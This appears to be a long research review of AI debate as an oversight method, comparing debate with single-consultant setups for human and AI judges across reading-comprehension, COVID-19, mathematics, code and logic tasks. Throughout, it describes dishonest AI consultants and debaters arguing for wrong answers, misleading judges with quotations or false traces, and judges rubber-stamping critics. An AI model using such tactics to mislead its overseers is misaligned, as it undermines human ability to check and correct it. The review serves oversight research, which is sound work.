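The table also shows that debate did better than consultancy because judges were much less likely to be talked out of right answers. In the COVID-19 experiment as a whole, judges lost 15% of their right answers in debate and 31% in consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, they lost 11% and 44%. Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting wrong answers, with rates of 45% and 46% in the COVID-19 experiment and 35% and 41% in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

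In the COVID-19 consultancies, when the consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge gave it up 51% of the time. Consultancy also gave judges false confidence. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between how sure people are and whether they are right. Lower is better, and always saying "50%" scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges became 16 points more confident during consultancy while their accuracy fell slightly.

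One reason to discount Rahman and colleagues' comparison somewhat is that the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. The debates came second, and their 51 judges were chosen from the 68 people who had already judged consultancies, partly for the thoughtfulness of their work.

Carro and colleagues' comparison has a different problem, because the two groups of judges weren't equally accurate at the start. Beforehand, 41.3% of the judges in debate were right, against 51.3% of those in consultancy. The debate judges therefore had more room to improve and less room to get worse, which could explain part of their larger gain.

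Applying each procedure's correction and loss rates to the same starting accuracy removes this problem:

| Share of judges right at the start | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 41.3% | 57.6% | 47% |
| 51.3% | 63% | 48.8% |

Debate's lead is then 10 to 14 points, down from the 19-point difference between the reported gains, so the unequal start explains only part of debate's advantage. With only 92 judges in debate and 80 in consultancy, the nine-point difference in their actual final accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the difference in loss rates is much less likely to be.

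Carro and colleagues' debate judges gave up wrong answers about three times as often as right ones, so they weren't switching at random either. Something in the debates was steering them towards the truth. Both rates are lower than the 45% and 24% one would infer by assuming these judges were as easy to correct as Trouche and colleagues' students.

How much they learned is less clear. Another 89 participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. For instance, someone persuaded that supersonic airliners existed should find it easier to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. These participants were right 58% of the time, against 51% on the question they had answered before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, since accuracy was almost the same as for judges who answered the question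 under debate. But the margin of error on that comparison is about 14 points either way, and 58% isn't reliably better than guessing.

At the rates in these two experiments, debate would stop helping once about three-quarters of judges already had the right answer. AI judges often start above that level.

### AI judges with and without instructed beliefs

When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges on the same questions, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that change could be due to chance, and made little difference to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, which is no better than guessing.

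Some of the contrast with the human judges comes from differences in starting accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 switched to a wrong answer on 10% of the questions it had first answered correctly, almost the same share as the human judges. If people had started at 85% accuracy and kept their own correction and loss rates, their accuracy would also have fallen, to about 81%. A judge can still improve from such a high start, as GPT-5.2 did.

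To create AI judges with wrong beliefs, Carro and colleagues told the models what to believe. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards its assigned belief after reading both sides. When that belief was right, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, as the model corrected only 13 of 172 wrong answers and abandoned 23 of 26 right ones. This looks like polarisation in a judge who has heard a full case for each side, which Landemore and Mercier's account doesn't predict. But Carro and colleagues had told the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if it met strong reasons, so it may just have been playing a role. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to move. When it was told to believe something false, its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after it read both sides.

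Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges were more accurate when assigned beliefs. They gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and opinions of their human participants, and its accuracy after debate was 78.5% when the debaters knew those details. Without a persona, its accuracy was 69.8%, close to the human judges' 70.1%. Debate beat consultancy with every kind of judge they tried.

They also tested AI judges, but not people, on claims about climate change. A misleading consultant again lowered the judges' accuracy a lot. Accuracy after debate was steadier but depended partly on which debater spoke first. About four in five of the climate claims were true, so a judge who always answered "true" would have scored about 80%. Overall accuracy on these claims is therefore a poor measure of how well a judge follows a debate.

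### Believing the AI instead of the evidence

Judges can also have prior beliefs about the AI itself. Someone who knows that a system is usually right has good reason to trust it, but may then miss its errors. *Confirmation bias* reports an experiment on this with 106 freelancers in the UK. Each answered 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched each question online for up to about 20 minutes. The AI was right 75% of the time.

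After their research, the freelancers were right 74% of the time, and those who also received an AI-written list of points to check were right 73% of the time. Both groups would have done just as well by agreeing with the AI on every question. The research also made them more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones.

Nobody in this experiment argued against the AI. People who expected its answer to be right were probably quick to find support for it and slow to look for evidence against it. An opposing debater would have had a reason to find that evidence for them. An earlier experiment in the same paper gives this idea some support. In it, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, and half of them first read an argument for each answer. Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. On average, someone who began 50% sure of the model's answer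 would have ended up 74% sure after reading the arguments, and 83% sure without reading them.

People who had read both arguments were more accurate on questions the model had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Their stated confidence also predicted less reliably whether they were right. The questions were a hard test for this kind of help because the model's answer was right on three of every four, so the argument against it was misleading three times as often as it was useful.

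## Information that only some participants hold

Everyone who tries the card problem or the bat-and-ball problem sees the same facts, so a group member with the right answer only has to explain what follows from them. On a jury or a hiring panel, each person may know things the others don't. Members then have to share those facts before the group can reason about them.

The hardest case is a hidden profile, in which each member's own facts favour the wrong option but the group's combined facts favour the right one. Suppose three people must decide whether a suspect committed a burglary, and the evidence consists of five facts of equal weight. The table adapts an example from *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*.

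| | Facts suggesting guilt | Facts suggesting innocence | Verdict they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | He owed money; a neighbour saw him nearby | He left no fingerprints | Guilty |
| Ben | He owed money; a neighbour saw him nearby | He had a train ticket for that evening | Guilty |
| Cleo | He owed money; a neighbour saw him nearby | Police found nothing stolen at his home | Guilty |
| All three together | Two facts | Three facts | Not guilty |

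The members would vote unanimously to convict him. A group that follows the truth-wins rule would convict him too, because nobody starts with the correct answer. The group can find it only by pooling what its members know.

Talking doesn't guarantee that they will. Suppose each person has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. Only one person can mention that the suspect left no fingerprints, so it comes up 40% of the time. Three people can mention his debts, so they come up 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time. On average, the discussion includes 2 × 0.78 = 1.6 facts suggesting guilt and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 suggesting innocence. More facts suggesting innocence than guilt come up, on average, only if each person mentions more than about 63% of what they know.

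### Why groups leave facts out

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, argued that, for this reason, discussions favour facts everyone already knows. They also expected people to bring up mostly facts that support the option they already prefer. In the burglary case, both biases work against the suspect.

In the experiment, 228 students met in groups of four to choose between three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight strengths where each rival had four. All three had four weaknesses. In some groups, every member read the full descriptions. In the rest, each member read only two of A's strengths but all four of A's weaknesses, along with all the strengths of at least one rival. The members of each group still had every fact between them, and the experimenters warned everyone that other members might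 have information they lacked.

When students read the full descriptions, 67% preferred A before the discussion, and 83% of the 18 groups chose A. When each student read only part of the descriptions, about 23% preferred A beforehand, and 7 of the 38 groups (18%) chose A. All seven included at least two members who had preferred A beforehand, so the pattern looks more like truth-supported wins than truth wins. Students in the divided groups remembered more of the winner's strengths after the discussion than before it, although most of them had already read about those strengths.

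Stasser and Titus had hoped that disagreement would help groups find the right option, A. In about half of the divided groups, they arranged the facts so that some members would favour B and others C. Only two of these 17 groups chose A, compared with five of the 21 groups whose facts all pointed to B.

Later experiments showed the same weakness. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to make the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the facts. If the eightfold difference is a ratio of odds, as is common in meta-analyses, and 80% of fully informed groups solve a task, then about 33% would solve it as a hidden profile.

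*‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two correlations from the same meta-analysis. Groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the unshared facts (*r* = 0.56). Decision quality was more weakly correlated with the proportion of the discussion spent on unshared facts (*r* = 0.25), so mentioning a fact at all may matter more than dwelling on it. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) reports a similar result for groups of three that had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

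Groups of AI models have the same problem. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) found consistent failures on a first set of hidden profiles, then introduced a benchmark of 65 such tasks. More discussion may not fix this. *Consilience* (2026) argues that extra agents or rounds don't guarantee better reasoning, because models can settle early on a persuasive wrong answer.

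### Proof makes a lone fact count

Groups look harder for unshared facts when they think a problem has a definite solution. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), Stasser and Stewart gave students a murder mystery and divided the critical clues among the members of each group. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to determine who was guilty, while others believed they didn't and would have to make a judgement. Among the groups that thought they could solve the case, 67% named the guilty suspect, compared with 35% of the others. The groups that thought they could solve it also spent more of their discussion on the critical clues.

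A group may not believe a new fact that one of its members mentions. In *Acceptance of Uncommon Information into Group Discussion* (Parks and Cowlin, 1996), groups of four discussed an issue after their members had read different facts about it. Some groups could get written summaries of the facts during the discussion, so a member who mentioned a new fact could prove that it came from the reading. These groups accepted a fact that only one member had read, but groups without the summaries accepted a new fact only if two members had read it. The difference was larger when the topic was familiar, perhaps because people expect to have already heard the important facts about a familiar topic.

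Laughlin and Ellis found the same relationship for answers. A debate judge can't rely on a second person to vouch for a fact, because the only other debater is trying to win the debate for the other side.

### Why opponents might reveal more

The reasons groups leave facts out mostly don't apply in a debate. In the usual debate experiment, both debaters have read the whole source, so no fact depends on one person remembering it. Any fact that hurts one side helps the other, so one of the debaters has a reason to mention it. Group members who discuss their preferences first also tend to stop looking for facts. Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 40% of groups solved a hidden profile when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they exchanged preferences first. Debaters state their preferences immediately, but a judge who knows those preferences were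 assigned can ignore them.

Debate should reveal decisive facts that a cooperative group, or a single adviser with something to hide, would leave out. But it should lead the judge to the right answer only if the judge can verify those facts, because debaters can also invent facts.

Psychologists have tried something close to this with groups. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues told each member of a three-person group to argue for a different candidate and against the other two. These groups mentioned more unshared facts than groups that talked freely, but their decisions were no better. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate did choose better than groups without one, though they cautioned that the benefit might shrink with stronger hidden profiles.

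A 2003 experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt suggests why hearing all the facts may not be enough. Participants received some information about job candidates, then read the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. Like debate judges, they took no part in the discussion. Most participants whose own information had been misleading still failed to pick the right candidate, because they gave more weight to facts that fitted their first preference. Nicholson and colleagues cite a later calculation that almost half of groups would fail for this reason alone.

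Debate should therefore work best for a judge who starts with no facts, and less well for one who starts with a misleading selection of them. The main debate experiments tested judges who started with no facts.

### Short debates about long stories

Researchers have mostly tested this with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Most of the debates used science-fiction stories of several thousand words. The debaters read the whole story, while the judge sees little or none of it. The questions are hard to answer by skimming, but careful readers agree on the answers.

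The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers argued for a right or a wrong answer to a question about a story and picked short extracts to support it. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also saw the extracts. Adding the written arguments didn't help.

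Neither argument replied to the other, so Parrish and colleagues added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The 16 judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer. They were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time without arguments, compared with 72.2% and 20.7% with arguments and rebuttals. When judges had stronger incentives to abstain, they gave fewer right and fewer wrong answers, and there was no reliable difference between the two conditions.

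These judges could read part of the story, and even those who saw no arguments saw the extracts the writers had chosen. The experiments therefore tested whether arguments help judges who also have verifiable evidence, and found no benefit. They didn't test how much a debate helps someone who has neither the text nor the extracts.

### Human debaters with a hidden text

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the story from judges completely in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their 19 participants, 12 of whom belonged to New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted quotations so that judges could see they were word for word. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. The researchers left out debate questions that one or two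 sentences of the story could answer.

Before reading any arguments, judges nearly always gave each answer a probability close to 50%. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and 74% of the 96 consultancies with human consultants (*p* = 0.04). The researchers estimated that even perfect judging would reach only about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or contained mistakes.

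The gain came from which facts the judge saw, not from a larger number of quotations. Debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for consultants, and debates took fewer rounds (2.7 against 4.0). In 52% of the consultancies that ended with a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent could quote it.

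Judges also trusted consultants too much. The experimenters scored each judge by the logarithm (base 2) of the probability the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50% and uses no extra rounds scores −1. The average was −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies. The penalty for extra rounds lowered the consultancy average by at most about 0.2, so those judges would have scored slightly below −1 even without it. They chose the right answer three times out of four but were too confident when they were wrong.

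Opponents also have to be good at finding evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78% of the time after 87 debates and 80% of the time after 76 consultancies, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the humans did, and over a third of the text it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. By comparison, dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time.

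Human debaters also missed evidence. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had not made good use of the story. In a third of them, the judge ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their mind, which left the other side no chance to reply.

### AI debaters selected for persuasion

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger AI debaters on the same kind of question. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model that hadn't seen the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The debates lasted three rounds and 900 words at most. Software marked a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched text in the story.

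The main test with human judges used 47 questions and collected 953 judgements. Its results appear below beside those of the earlier experiments.

| Experiment | Debate | Consultancy | Judge without arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, two turns, human debaters | 72% | Not tested | 75%, with extracts and limited access to the story |
| Michael, human debaters | 84% | 74% | About 50%, from the judges' first estimates |
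| Michael, AI debaters | 78% | 80% | About 50%, from the judges' first estimates |
| Khan, AI debaters, human judges | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan, AI debaters, AI judges | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The human judges came close to the 89% that people scored on QuALITY's hard questions with the full text, but the figures aren't quite comparable because Khan and colleagues had removed ambiguous questions. If unaided judges are right 60% of the time, a debate that raises their accuracy to 88% must correct at least 70% of their wrong answers (28 in every 40). This is well above the 45% in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates. But people often already had views about masks and vaccines, while someone who has never seen a story has no reason to cling to a guess about it.

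Selecting for persuasiveness made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. As debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. Better quoting is probably part of the reason, since a debater arguing for the right answer has more supporting passages in the story to quote. GPT-4-Turbo, the most persuasive model, relied mainly on verified quotations, and selecting its best arguments increased the number of verified quotations.

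Mercier's account of reasoning suggests that judges should do better if they can state their objections, but Khan and colleagues found that letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. This may be because opponents who have read the story already raise the points that an uninformed judge would ask about. Questions may still help a judge who has seen the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

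This helps explain Parrish and colleagues' negative result. Michael and colleagues suggested that their debates succeeded because the debates were longer, judges could ask questions, and the judges knew less to begin with. The finding about questions weakens the explanation that asking them helped. Length is also a doubtful explanation, since Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds. The remaining explanations are that Michael and colleagues' judges knew less at the start and that Parrish and colleagues' comparison group already had the best extracts.

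Arnesen and colleagues' experiment with trained debaters helps separate the effect of evidence from that of rebuttal. It also used stories that the judge couldn't read, but the judge was an AI model. The consultancy column is for a single consultant.

| Questions | Debate | Double consultancy | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 82.5% | 82.2% | 73.5% |
| Hard | 65.7% | 62.0% | 56.7% |

Debate's lead over consultancy was nine points in both rows. Hearing a case for each side accounted for nearly all of that lead on easy questions but only about five points on hard ones, where rebuttal may have added the other four. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also reports that judges did equally well with one round and with two. Having someone look for evidence on each side seems to matter more than the exchange that follows.

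### What a verified quotation proves

A verified quotation works like the written summaries in Parks and Cowlin's experiment, because it lets a single debater establish a fact without anyone else vouching for it. It helps meet two of the four conditions for demonstrability by giving the judge information that only the debaters had and by making part of the honest debater's case easy to recognise as sound.

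If quotations are why debate works on these questions, removing them should lower the judge's accuracy. To test this, Khan and colleagues gave an AI judge arguments and quotations together, arguments alone, or quotations alone. Accuracy fell when debaters could only argue, because those with the wrong answer could lie more easily, and was highest when they could only quote. The same was true in consultancy. Debaters' own explanations seem to have helped the dishonest side more than the honest one, which fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that extracts helped judges and arguments didn't.

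Judges who know nothing about a topic especially need this protection. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes conversations in which AI models tried to persuade people of true or false claims. When people had little confidence in their own answer, the models were equally persuasive whether the claim was true or false. Arguing for a falsehood was less effective only when the person was already confident of the truth. Someone judging a debate about a story they haven't read doesn't start with that confidence.

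The software checks only that the quoted words appear in the text, not what they mean or whether the next page contradicts them. Parrish and colleagues print a debate about an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer is that the ship mainly wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's remark that its masters "will be displeased" if the captives arrive damaged. The writer with the wrong answer added that the masters were probably bounty hunters.

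The honest writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. That is decisive if true, but no quotation can prove that something is missing from a text. The judge has to reason that an opponent who had found a mention of bounty hunters would have quoted it. The judge can make this inference only in a debate, and it is only as reliable as the opponent's search of the text. It also fails when the liar can present an ambiguous passage as the missing evidence, as this one did.

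### Questions that no quotation settles

The stories suit debate better than many questions for advanced AI will, because everything relevant is in one document that both sides accept as the final authority, and a few per cent of it is usually enough to decide between the answers. Judges also know that one of the two answers is correct, like the groups in Stasser and Stewart's experiment who believed they could solve the murder. Someone checking an AI system's answer to an open question may not know whether any decisive evidence exists.

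Outside fiction, a quotation is weaker evidence. An exact quotation from a scientific article shows what the article says, but the study may be flawed, and other studies may disagree. Judges in the COVID-19 debates, who couldn't open the quoted web pages, were right about 70% of the time. Those debates differed from the story debates in many other ways, so the lower figure doesn't measure how much weaker evidence reduces accuracy. But it shows that having text to quote doesn't guarantee the accuracy that judges reached on stories.

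Khan and colleagues suggest that other subjects will need other evidence, such as simulations for mathematics and experimental data for physics. Debaters could then show the judge a result that neither of them controls. Such evidence is harder to provide for knowledge that a model has absorbed from very many examples. An experienced doctor may recognise that a patient is seriously ill without being able to name the sign they are responding to, and a model could be in a similar position. Michael and colleagues list this as an open problem for debate, because a debater with such knowledge may have no short piece of evidence to offer.

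The judge's own information could also be a problem. People overseeing an AI system will often have read part of the relevant material, and that part may be misleading. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's readers mostly failed in that situation, even though they had every fact. Researchers could test this by giving judges a few genuine but misleading extracts before a story debate. If debate judges behave like those readers, they should be less accurate than judges who see no extracts beforehand, even when the honest debater quotes the passage that settles the question.

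## Problems where the judge lacks skill rather than facts

In a debate about a hidden story, the honest debater can quote the sentence the judge is missing. In logic, mathematics and programming, the most intellective subjects, the judge often has every fact but lacks the skill to work out what follows. Laughlin and Ellis found that one correct member was generally enough to persuade a group on mathematics problems, so a simple reading of their work predicts that debate will help most in these subjects.

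But the members of those groups were peers, while a debate judge may be much less capable than the debaters. A judge who can't follow a proof has only the word of two experts, one vouching for the answer and the other rejecting it. Debate should therefore work as a demonstration only when the judge can check the point in dispute.

### A criticism the judge can check

Suppose a program has to find the largest total of any unbroken run of one or more numbers in a list. For the list 4, −1, 3, the answer is 6, the total of the whole list. The program adds each number to a running total and remembers the highest total so far, starting from zero. If the running total drops below zero, the program resets it to zero.

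A critic might write, "Try −3, −1, −2. The correct answer is −1, but the program gives 0." The judge can trace this by hand without trusting the critic or knowing how to write the program. Each number takes the running total below zero, so the highest total never rises above its starting value of 0.

Another critic might make a false objection that sounds expert: "The program throws away its total whenever it drops below zero, so it can lose numbers that belong to the best run." The best run never begins with numbers that add up to less than zero, because leaving them out would make the total higher. A judge who doesn't see this can only rely on the critic's word.

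Now suppose the programmer fixes the starting value. If a critic repeats the first objection, the judge can trace the same three numbers and get −1. The second objection sounds as convincing as before, so a judge who trusts it would reject a correct program.

A debater can prove that a program is wrong by giving one input on which it fails, but can't prove that a program is right this way. Checkable criticism should therefore help judges more with rejecting wrong answers than with accepting right ones.

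### Mixed results on nine tasks

In 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared information gaps with skill gaps across nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, including school mathematics, logic and difficult science questions, the debaters and judge saw the same material. The ninth used questions with images. Both debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

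Debate beat consultancy on every task, a low bar when the consultant is wrong half the time. Debate also beat direct answering when there was a hidden article, except with the weakest judge. On the five text tasks with no information gap, the comparison with direct answering depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
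| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No reliable difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Part of the difference between the two kinds of task is that judges who can't see the article start out close to guessing. But more persuasive debaters also made judges more accurate when the article was hidden, and had little effect when judges and debaters had the same information. We would expect this if judges can check a quotation but can't follow a better argument.

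Checking an argument helps only if the judge has the skill to check it. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no reliable difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that weak judges relied on their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better reasoning.

Debate did have one advantage that matters for training. When a consultant chose which answer to defend, it convinced judges about as easily when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When a debater chose and an opponent argued for the other answer, judges were much better at spotting wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

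### Harder problems and a critic who can agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), used newer models and harder problems. They took mathematics problems from three olympiad-level collections and programming problems from contests. The logic problems came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

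One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second model, the critic, assesses whether it is right and explains why. The two then exchange rebuttals, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The critic may agree with the proposer, so this procedure is less adversarial than the AI debate that Irving and colleagues proposed. In consultancy, a single model writes a solution and defends it. The consultant chooses its own answer, which makes the comparison with debate fairer.

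Many of the solutions were right, so a judge could get a respectable accuracy by accepting everything. To avoid rewarding this, Elasky and colleagues used a score called macro-F1. If *A* is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, *R* the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and *E* the number of mistaken verdicts, the score is

½ × [2*A* / (2*A* + *E*) + 2*R* / (2*R* + *E*)].

A perfect judge has a macro-F1 of 1. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

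The table gives the scores for all eight combinations of subject and models. In "solution only", the judge saw the solution without any further argument. In "first criticism", it also saw the critic's opening message but no rebuttals.

| Subject | Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | First criticism | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
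| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
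| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate reliably beat consultancy in five of the eight rows: both logic rows, the first two mathematics rows and the first code row. In those rows, plain accuracy rose by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. There was no reliable difference in the other three.

Debate looks less helpful when compared with showing the judge only the solution. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 on mathematics after a debate and 0.750 after seeing only the solution. Debate appeared to help this judge only because a consultant's explanations lowered its score. In the other four rows where debate beat consultancy, debate also beat the solution alone, by 0.05 to 0.19.

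As the failing input example suggests, most of the improvement over consultancy came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the first code row, the judge accepted about 61% of the wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate, but rejected correct programs about equally often. Opus 4.5 is a partial exception because, compared with seeing only the solution, it improved mainly by accepting correct grids that it would otherwise have rejected.

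One commenter, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 might favour debate just because consultancy makes judges say "right" more often. Elasky and colleagues calculated what judges would score if they said "right" as often as they actually did, but at random. On the first code row, random answers would give debate an advantage of only 0.011, but the actual advantage was 0.141.

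### The first criticism did most of the work

Rebuttals added almost nothing to judges' scores. When judges saw only the first criticism, their scores were within 0.02 of those with full debate in seven of the eight rows, and higher in the eighth.

Refutation can still help, because the critic's first message is itself a reply to the proposer's solution. It can name a failing input or an example grid that the proposed rule doesn't fit. The later rebuttals mostly gave the judge nothing new to check. Hearing from a second model wasn't enough by itself. On code, adding a second consultant that wrote and defended its own solution produced no reliable gain for the Qwen3.5-35B judge and made the Qwen3-4B judge worse.

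### The critic has to know more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

The first condition resembles the requirement that a group contain somebody who knows the answer. Meeting it is different from being good at solving problems. In the logic and code experiments, every debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those whose debates didn't help. For debate to help, the critic had to be better at checking than the judge. On code, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at checking than its judge was when given only the solution, and the critic paired with Qwen3-4B was less than one point better than its judge.

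Replacing the judge with a stronger one gives more direct evidence. When Qwen3.5-122B judged the existing code debates in place of Qwen3.5-35B, the score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the score after debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.03 because the stronger judge could already find many of the errors the critic would have pointed out.

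Debate's lead also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer and test the solution independently, which sometimes led it to invent faults in correct programs. With a simpler prompt, Qwen3.5-35B did better after consultancy, and debate's lead fell from 0.14 to 0.07. The larger figure therefore probably overstates how much the critic contributed.

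### Verification and testimony

A judge can gain from a critic without understanding anything the critic says. Suppose a judge working alone is right 80% of the time and a critic is right 90% of the time. The judge can also reach 90% by copying the critic's verdict every time, but copying gives the judge no protection if the critic starts lying.

Cases where the critic is wrong can show whether judges are copying the critic or checking its claims. A judge who always copied would get none of these cases right, while a perfect checker would get them all. The judges fell in between. Recall, the share of cases a judge identifies correctly, dropped from 0.875 to 0.466 for Qwen3.5-35B when the critic was wrong, and from 0.903 to 0.564 for the gpt-oss judge. Critics tend to be wrong about harder questions, which explains some of this drop. Elasky and colleagues still think much of debate's benefit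 probably comes from judges "rubber stamping" a better-informed critic.

The judges that didn't benefit on code were especially likely to stop checking for themselves when there was a critic. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. The judges that did benefit on code and logic checked in at least 78% of cases, with or without a critic. Another AI model labelled whether a judge had done its own checking, and no human checked how reliable those labels were, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain differences this large.

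One debate shows how a checkable criticism can fail. The gpt-oss proposer wrote a program that printed 4 for the input 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic correctly said that the program failed on 0, but misreported what it printed. The judge then wrongly wrote that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

A judge who could run the program would have seen the 4 immediately. Under Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, running the program makes the answer demonstrable to someone who can't trace code. It would also expose false criticisms. Critics objected to a correct solution in 3% to 11% of the code debates and less than 2% of the logic debates. In the code debates, they had usually made a mistake while tracing the program. A made-up trace looks plausible to a judge who doesn't repeat it, while a made-up rule for a grid puzzle has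 to fit several visible examples.

The two conditions are still a tentative explanation. In the logic and code experiments, both conditions failed in the same two pairings of debaters and judges, so the results can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The judge and critic also came from the same or closely related model families, so they may share blind spots that would make it harder for the judge to notice when the critic is wrong.

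### Why an earlier trial went the other way

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results for debate. GPT-5-mini debated with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B as the judge, on programming tasks and an earlier set of ARC grid puzzles. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one. In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the proposed solutions did at least as well as judges who saw a debate.

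Half of the comparisons used two proposers, each defending its own solution. The judge could accept both, one or neither. On the programming tasks, when both GPT-5-mini proposers were wrong, the judge's verdicts were 62% accurate after consultancy and 11% after debate. Seeing two confident models answer each other's objections apparently persuaded the judge that at least one must be right. This is a serious weakness for oversight because it occurs when all the AI systems are wrong.

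Elasky and colleagues later dropped the two-proposer format, reasoning that debaters have no incentive to engage with each other if the judge assesses only their own answers. But the format explains only part of the earlier failure. Debate did reliably worse in six of the eight comparisons with two proposers, and also in five of the eight with a proposer and a critic.

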